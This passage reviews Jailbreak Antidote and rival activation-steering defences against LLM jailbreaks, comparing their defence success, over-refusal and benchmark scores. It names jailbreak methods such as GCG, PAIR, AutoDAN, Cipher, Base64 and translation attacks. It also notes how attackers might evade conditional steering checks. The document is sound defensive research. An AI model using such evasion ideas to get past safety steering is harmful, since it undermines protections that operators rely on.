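Nearly all of the scores fall on the same side of 50%, which is still a little suspicious, and the way Shen and colleagues chose α may be the reason. The paper doesn't say which data they used to pick each model's value from the 20 they sampled. If they used the test prompts, the reported scores are partly high by chance, because each is the best of several. For Llama-3-8B, about ten of the 20 values would be positive. If none of those ten changed the quality of the answers, the best of ten independent measurements would average about 52.7%, close to the 52.4% average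 of the seven models above 50% (counting the duplicated rows once). This estimate somewhat overstates the effect of the selection, because neighbouring values of α give similar answers, and Shen and colleagues presumably wanted a high DSR as well.

Selecting α on the test data would raise the DSR too, and the rival defenses did not have this advantage because they ran at their original settings on every model. Shen and colleagues checked for a different kind of leak by comparing the prompts used to find the safety direction with those in JailbreakBench, and found little overlap in wording. This makes it less likely that the direction is fitted to the test requests, but it doesn't address how they chose α. They could have ruled out an effect from selecting α by choosing it on half of the 100 requests and reporting results on the other half.

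This kind of luck might change the win rate by about 3 points, but the gap between Jailbreak Antidote and SemanticSmoothLLM is 13 to 25 points, so that comparison still holds. With a well-chosen α, Jailbreak Antidote seems to do little harm to performance on ordinary requests, but there is no good evidence that it improves performance.

Shen and colleagues also ran two multiple-choice tests on Llama-3-8B. Its score rose from 66.7 to 67.4 on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, and from 82.2 to 82.5 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. These results suggest that adjusting the hidden states doesn't damage what the model knows. They are less informative about over-refusal, because researchers usually score such tests by checking which listed option gets the highest probability from the model, so it has no chance to refuse.

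### The missing test of over-refusal

Over-refusal happens mostly with harmless requests that look harmful. AlpacaEval contains few of those, so a model could refuse every question about the history of poisons and hardly lose any points.

JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless prompts that cover much the same topics as its harmful ones, which makes them suitable for testing whether defended models refuse borderline requests. Shen and colleagues measured a high similarity between the two sets (0.84, where 1 means identical texts) but did not report how often the defended models refused the harmless prompts. Their refusal counts for the two Llama 3 models come from AlpacaEval, so they don't show how many borderline requests the models refuse at the settings used for the main results, which is what an operator would most want to know.

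### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In the main tests, Shen and colleagues used static attacks, sending every model and defence a set of prompts that had already worked in earlier studies. This saves a great deal of computation, but it favours the defence, because a real attacker can keep trying until something gets past it. A prompt tuned against one undefended model may also depend on details of that model, so almost any disturbance can break it, even one that has little to do with safety.

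Shen and colleagues added a test with adaptive attacks to the published version. They fixed the vector, the mask and α, then used GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm) to search for prompts that jailbreak the defended model. Each cell gives the DSR without and with Jailbreak Antidote.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 46 → 83 | 78 → 91 | 67 → 86 |
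| Llama-2-13B | 70 → 86 | 85 → 93 | 76 → 87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73 → 93 | 89 → 95 | 78 → 91 |

The defence helped against adaptive attacks in all nine cases, which is better evidence than the static results. It was less effective against these attacks, however. On Llama-3-8B, 5% to 9% of adaptive attacks succeeded, roughly ten times the 0.6% rate for static ones. The ratio is approximate because the two tests used different mixes of attacks.

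Of these three models, only Llama-3-8B also appears in the main table. The other two are older Llama 2 models. There are no adaptive results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whose static scores were already below 80%, or for Llama-3-70B. Llama-3-70B's perfect score therefore means only that about 1,000 reused prompts failed.

It is also unclear how strong the adaptive attacks were. The paper doesn't report how many search steps or queries each one had. The undefended Llama-3-8B resisted the three attacks 73% to 89% of the time, compared with an average of 68.9% for the static prompts. This may be because the static set contains other kinds of attack, or because the searches were short. All three attacks are also general-purpose methods, and none specifically looks for prompts that move the hidden state against the safety direction, which an attacker who knew the vector could try.

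### The missing rivals

All six defences in the main comparison work on the prompt, and the two fine-tuned models represent retraining. Shen and colleagues did not test any other steering method, including the earlier one by Zou and colleagues. A plain refusal direction with an equally well-tuned α might have done just as well in these tests. The results are good evidence that steering can balance safety and helpfulness better than paraphrasing and smoothing, but they don't show whether principal components and a 5% mask are a good way to steer.

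## How does it compare with other steering defences?

At least two other groups have since compared Jailbreak Antidote with other steering methods and proposed their own, mostly to fix its main weakness. Jailbreak Antidote pushes the model towards refusal as strongly for an ordinary question as for a jailbreak.

### How each method treats a harmless prompt

CAST (Conditional Activation Steering; Bruce Lee and colleagues, ICLR 2025) steers only when a prompt looks harmful. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets the strength separately for each prompt. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed vector with a matrix that computes a steering vector from each hidden state. In the table, r is a refusal direction and λ is a strength, like α in Jailbreak Antidote.

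| Method | New hidden state | Push on a harmless prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak Antidote | h + α(d ⊙ m) | Same as on a harmful prompt |
| CAST | h + λr if the prompt looks harmful, otherwise h | None, if the check is right |
| AdaSteer | h + λᵣv₁ + λ꜀v₂ | Two pushes that should roughly cancel |
| AlphaSteer | h + λΔh | Close to zero |

**CAST** compares the prompt's hidden state with a stored "condition" vector, using cosine similarity, and adds r only if the result falls on the harmful side of a threshold. Its performance therefore depends on how accurate that check is. When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on three models, most maths problems fell on the harmful side, and all three models scored 0% on two maths tests. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues described in January 2026, is also conditional, changing hidden states only when they leave a normal range.

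**AdaSteer** uses two directions. The rejection direction is the mean hidden state of harmful requests that the model refuses, minus the mean of harmful requests that it answers. The harmfulness direction, despite its name, points towards harmlessness. It is the mean for harmless requests that the model answers, minus the mean for harmful ones that it answers. The software measures how far a prompt lies along each direction and sets the two strengths with straight-line formulas, within upper and lower limits:

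λᵣ = wᵣ · (position along the rejection direction) + bᵣ

λ꜀ = w꜀ · (position along the harmfulness direction) + b꜀

To fit these lines, Zhao, Guo and colleagues recorded how strongly they had to steer the model on various prompts before its answer changed. To find the directions, they needed only 15 harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B had answered, and 5 for Gemma-2-9B. On Llama, ordinary AlpacaEval instructions got an average λᵣ of 0.09 and λ꜀ of 0.22, while AutoDAN jailbreaks got 0.22 and 0.03.

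AdaSteer uses two directions, but it is closer to Jailbreak Antidote than this suggests. Its second steering vector, v₂, is the harmfulness direction projected onto the rejection direction, so by the paper's formula both steering vectors at a given layer lie along the rejection direction. The harmfulness direction only helps determine how far the hidden state moves. In effect, AdaSteer adds a fixed vector with a different α for each prompt.

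That adjustment seems to matter a lot. Removing the second push on Llama barely changed the DSR (91.9% to 91.6%), but it cut the share of borderline harmless prompts that the model answered from 97.8% to 74.4%. This is better evidence than a comparison with a rival method, because the attacks, judge and code stayed the same.

**AlphaSteer** builds its matrix in two steps, Δ = AP. P is a projection that removes the directions in which harmless prompts have most of their hidden state, so Ph is close to zero for a harmless prompt. Sheng and colleagues then choose A by least squares, so that it turns whatever remains of a harmful prompt's hidden state into the refusal direction:

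minimise ‖APH − R‖ + c‖AP‖

Each column of H is the hidden state of one harmful prompt, every column of R is r, and the second term discourages large entries.

Harmless prompts use every direction at least a little, so the method needs a cutoff for what counts as "close to zero". Sheng and colleagues kept the 60% of directions that harmless prompts used least. Keeping 99% raised the DSR on Llama from 91.9% to 98.8%, but lowered the average of four usefulness tests from 67.3 to 42.1. The method also needs many harmless examples. With 3,000 instead of about 14,000, the same average fell to 52.9, below the 64.0 they measured for Jailbreak Antidote. An operator whose users ask unusual questions might see a similar loss.

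Multiplying by a matrix also takes more compute than adding a vector. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, computing Δh takes about 17 million multiplications per token at each steered layer, or roughly 8% of what a layer of Llama-3.1-8B already does. This is a manageable amount of extra compute, though Jailbreak Antidote adds almost none.

One advantage of adding the same vector every time is that an attacker has no check to evade. CAST and AlphaSteer apply little or no steering to a harmful prompt whose hidden state looks harmless. Even so, AlphaSteer held up well when Sheng and colleagues ran GCG against the defended model for 200 steps. The DSR was 57.5% without a defence, 79.5% with a fixed refusal vector and 95.5% with AlphaSteer. But GCG doesn't try to make a prompt's hidden state look harmless, so an attack designed to do that might succeed more often.

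### Jailbreak Antidote in other groups' tests

Zhao, Guo and colleagues applied seven attacks to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Three were familiar kinds of attack: the AIM persona, GCG and AutoDAN. The other four disguise the request:

- Cipher writes it in code.
- Jailbroken uses encodings such as Base64.
- Multilingual translates it into languages with little training data.
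- ReNeLLM hides it inside a task such as editing a program.

They also used two test sets, XSTest and OKTest, to measure compliance, which is the share of borderline harmless prompts that the model fully answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Defence | DSR | Compliance | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.1 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| | Jailbreak Antidote | 76.6 | 91.5 | 45.9 |
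| | CAST | 63.4 | 95.0 | 37.7 |
| | AdaSteer | 91.9 | 97.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 41.4 | 95.0 | 50.0 |
| | Jailbreak Antidote | 69.6 | 93.2 | 42.9 |
| | CAST | 42.0 | 95.6 | 47.9 |
| | AdaSteer | 91.7 | 91.1 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 30.3 | 86.3 | 50.0 |
| | Jailbreak Antidote | 41.6 | 83.4 | 47.3 |
| | CAST | 34.1 | 82.0 | 50.3 |
| | AdaSteer | 85.9 | 92.8 | 48.3 |

Two of the printed numbers need correcting. For Jailbreak Antidote on Qwen, the paper gives a compliance of 92.15%, but the scores on the two test sets average 93.15%, which the table uses. The undefended Llama scores average 44.6%, not the printed 38.1%. *TERM*, the 2026 steering defence, lists the same scores except for the Multilingual attack, where it has 22% instead of 67%. Its scores do average 38.1%, so the error is probably in that one entry. The difference matters because Jailbreak Antidote scored 44% on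 this attack, which is double 22% but would be a serious loss from 67%.

Jailbreak Antidote lowered compliance by only two or three points on each model. This partly fills a gap left by Shen and colleagues, who did not test borderline prompts. On Qwen, it answered slightly more borderline prompts than AdaSteer did. Its protection varied by attack and by model. On Gemma, about two thirds of the total gain came from ReNeLLM, where the DSR rose from 27% to 78%, while the scores for AIM, Cipher and Multilingual stayed at 6%, 0% and 1%. On Qwen, Cipher rose from 0% to 72% and Multilingual from 14% to 78%, but ReNeLLM stayed at 3%.

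Sheng and colleagues tested the same three models with six of the same attacks, but replaced Multilingual with PAIR. They measured compliance only on XSTest and added 100 questions each from the maths tests MATH and GSM8K.

| Model | Defence | DSR | Compliance | Win rate | MATH | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 49.4 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 45 | 81 |
| | Jailbreak Antidote | 76.9 | 84.8 | 47.3 | 43 | 81 |
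| | AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 46 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 67 | 96 |
| | Jailbreak Antidote | 47.1 | 89.2 | 32.4 | 56 | 78 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 48.1 | 65 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 44 | 79 |
| | Jailbreak Antidote | 43.9 | 70.8 | 36.8 | 38 | 68 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 48.5 | 43 | 79 |

(The undefended Llama average is 48.0 in the paper's main table, but 49.4 in some of the later ones, which matches the individual scores.)

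Here Jailbreak Antidote looks considerably worse. It reduced compliance by 8 to 11 points on every model, and on Qwen and Gemma it also worsened maths and general answers. Shen and colleagues saw no such damage, but they tested knowledge only with multiple-choice questions on Llama-3-8B.

Sheng and colleagues also added their own refusal direction to every prompt. This is close to the missing comparison between Jailbreak Antidote and a plain refusal direction. It stopped 99% to 100% of attacks on all three models, but compliance on Llama fell to 4%. The steering was evidently far too strong for ordinary use, so the result doesn't show how weaker steering would compare with Jailbreak Antidote.

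### Why the scores disagree

On Llama-3.1-8B, the three groups measured almost the same DSR for Jailbreak Antidote: 78.0%, 76.6% and 76.9%. This is partly a coincidence, because the undefended model scored 63.1% in the original tests and much less in the two later tests by rival groups. The method therefore raised DSR by 15 points in the original tests and by about 38 and 28 points in the later ones. On Gemma-2-9B, it reached 78.1% in the original tests but only 41.6% and 43.9% in the later ones.

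The choice of attacks explains some of this, but not all of it. Shen and colleagues used no ciphers, translations or nested tasks, and they computed the safety direction from plainly worded requests, so it would plausibly work less well on a request in Base64. But they also used AIM, a persona prompt, and Jailbreak Antidote made no difference to it on Gemma in the AdaSteer tests.

The judges also had different instructions. Shen and colleagues counted anything short of a complete harmful answer as a successful defence. Zhao, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the reply explicitly rejected the request, so a vague or garbled reply counted as a successful attack. This difference probably affects the encoded attacks most. In one of the AlphaSteer examples, the undefended Llama responds to a Base64 request with Base64 that decodes to nonsense, which is useless to an attacker but is not a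 refusal.

Tuning is probably the largest problem. The right α differs from model to model, but neither group's description of its baselines gives the α, mask or layers it used for Jailbreak Antidote. Zhao, Guo and colleagues show results for a range of settings on Llama, where their DSR agrees with the original. On Gemma, the small gain and nearly intact win rate are what one would expect from too weak a push.

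The AlphaSteer results look like a different failure from over-refusal. With Jailbreak Antidote, Llama responds to a request for the plot of *Breaking Bad* with a list of influential books, and Qwen responds to a question about the rules of kickball with database code. Steering too strongly or at the wrong layers could produce such text.

The choice of layers could easily have this much effect. In *TERM*, moving a different kind of intervention from layer 12 to layer 32, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, raised refusals on XSTest from about 1% to 99%. Research on another method, Activation Boundary Defense, found that the low and middle layers were decisive. Since Shen and colleagues don't specify which layers they used, even a careful rival team could choose the wrong ones.

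The two papers also report very different results for other baselines, although they share three authors, take 100 requests from the same collection and use GPT-4o as the judge. Results differ even for undefended models, with Qwen2.5-7B resisting AIM 92% of the time in the AdaSteer tests and 25% in the AlphaSteer tests. CAST's DSR on Gemma was 34% in one paper and 73% in the other, while its win rate was 50% and 25%. Surgical, which removes a direction linked to false refusals, scored 40% and 80% on Qwen.

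In both papers, the new method comes out far ahead of everything it was compared with, except the paper's own deliberately crude fixed vector. But each team tuned its method on data that Jailbreak Antidote never had. AdaSteer's validation set included four persona jailbreaks, and about half of AlphaSteer's 2,000 harmful training prompts came from a jailbreak collection. Both teams kept the test attacks out of this data, but it still gave their methods an advantage. Choosing the push for each prompt probably helps, as AdaSteer's internal comparison suggests, but the size of the lead over Jailbreak Antidote is much less certain.

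### Copied baselines and newer models

*TERM* does without a safety direction altogether. It tracks how widely the model spreads its attention while writing, compared with when it was reading the prompt. If attention becomes unusually diffuse, the software shrinks or even reverses the update that one layer adds to the hidden state. It multiplies the update by

ω = 1 − βC, kept between −1 and 1

where C, a running score between 0 and 1, rises when the attention stays diffuse, and β sets the sensitivity. For an ordinary prompt, C should stay near zero and the update should pass through almost unchanged.

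TERM reports defence success rates of 97.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, 98.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and 89.3% on Gemma-2-9B, higher than those it lists for Jailbreak Antidote and AdaSteer. It also reports less over-refusal than AlphaSteer, with refusal rates on XSTest of 1.2%, 1.2% and 5.2% on the same three models, against 8.8%, 4.4% and 20.8%.

The AlphaSteer figures are identical to those from Sheng and colleagues, so they apparently did not come from a new test. In the earlier test, the undefended models already failed to answer 7.6%, 2.8% and 18.0% of the same prompts, so AlphaSteer itself added only one to three percentage points of over-refusal. On Gemma, AlphaSteer also stopped more attacks than TERM, 99.3% against 89.2% across the six types of attack used to test both.

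The scores for Jailbreak Antidote match those in the AdaSteer paper in the same way, and mixing tests may matter more here. *TERM* lists a DSR of 0% for undefended Llama on the Cipher attack. But a version of TERM with one component switched off, which stopped none of the AIM prompts and 3% of the Multilingual ones, still scored 99% on Cipher. Such a weak defence is unlikely to have blocked nearly every coded request, so it is more likely that the new tests used different Cipher prompts or judged the replies differently. On Gemma, Cipher accounts for 14 points of TERM's 48-point lead over Jailbreak Antidote.

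*TERM* also tests its defence on newer models, but doesn't test any rival defences on them. Qwen3.5-9B resisted the seven attacks 94.6% of the time with no defence and 95.6% with TERM. Qwen3-8B went from 66.7% to 68.4%, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 44.6% to 87.0%. These figures can't show how Jailbreak Antidote would do on the same models. On Qwen3.5-9B, no defence could gain more than about five points against these attacks, so a useful comparison on that model would need stronger attacks.

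### Another meaning of "sparse"

Jailbreak Antidote changes only a few of the raw numbers in a hidden state, whereas other methods, including Sparse Representation Steering, change only a few of the features learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then converts the list back. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, or feature, stands for something more specific than a raw number does.

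Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, presented a method of this kind, CC-Delta, at an ICML 2026 workshop. It works as follows:

1. Run a harmful request through the model on its own, then inside a jailbreak that contains the same words.
2. Compare the features on the tokens of the request itself, ignoring the rest of the jailbreak.
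3. Over about 2,000 such pairs, keep the features that a statistical test finds to shift consistently in one direction.
4. Rank them by their typical shift relative to its spread, and select the top n.
5. At run time, move the selected features back by their average shift, multiplied by a strength α.

Effective settings often used tens to hundreds of features. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features, so 100 would be less than 0.1% of them.

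Despite this machinery, CC-Delta treats harmless prompts just as Jailbreak Antidote does. Converting features back to a hidden state is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so for fixed settings the whole procedure reduces to

h′ = h + αW(m ⊙ s)

where s holds the average shifts, m selects the features and W is the autoencoder's decoding matrix. An operator can compute the added vector once and discard the autoencoder. On Llama, this cut the time for the steering step from 2.2 to 0.08 milliseconds per token. The vector comes from few features but will usually change most of the raw numbers, so a method can be sparse in one sense and not in the other.

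Assogba and colleagues compared CC-Delta with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds the average difference between the raw hidden states and uses no autoencoder. They trained both on five jailbreak templates and tested them with thirteen attacks on four models. CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better on all four models, including against attacks unlike those in training and adaptive attacks with PAIR. It also did better in 11 of 12 comparisons of knowledge, instruction following and fluency, and tied in the other.

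The advantage seems to come from combining the autoencoder with the other techniques. When Assogba and colleagues dropped both token matching and statistical selection on Llama, steering with the autoencoder's features made the model very safe but nearly useless. Token matching without the autoencoder also failed, because steering harder no longer improved safety.

The comparison somewhat favours CC-Delta. Assogba and colleagues picked the layer that suited CC-Delta best, where they had a choice, and used it for CAA as well. CC-Delta also has two settings to adjust, the number of features and the strength, while CAA has one. The extra setting gives CC-Delta more combinations to try, which makes it easier to find a good one at each level of usefulness.

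Jailbreak Antidote was not among the baselines, and CAA is only a rough substitute. CAA learns from jailbreaks, which Shen and colleagues deliberately left out, and it has no mask. Still, the results suggest that an operator who wants a single fixed vector might find a better one than Jailbreak Antidote's. It would still have side effects, since with CC-Delta the models became worse at following instructions roughly in proportion to the gain in safety, even when their factual knowledge hardly changed.
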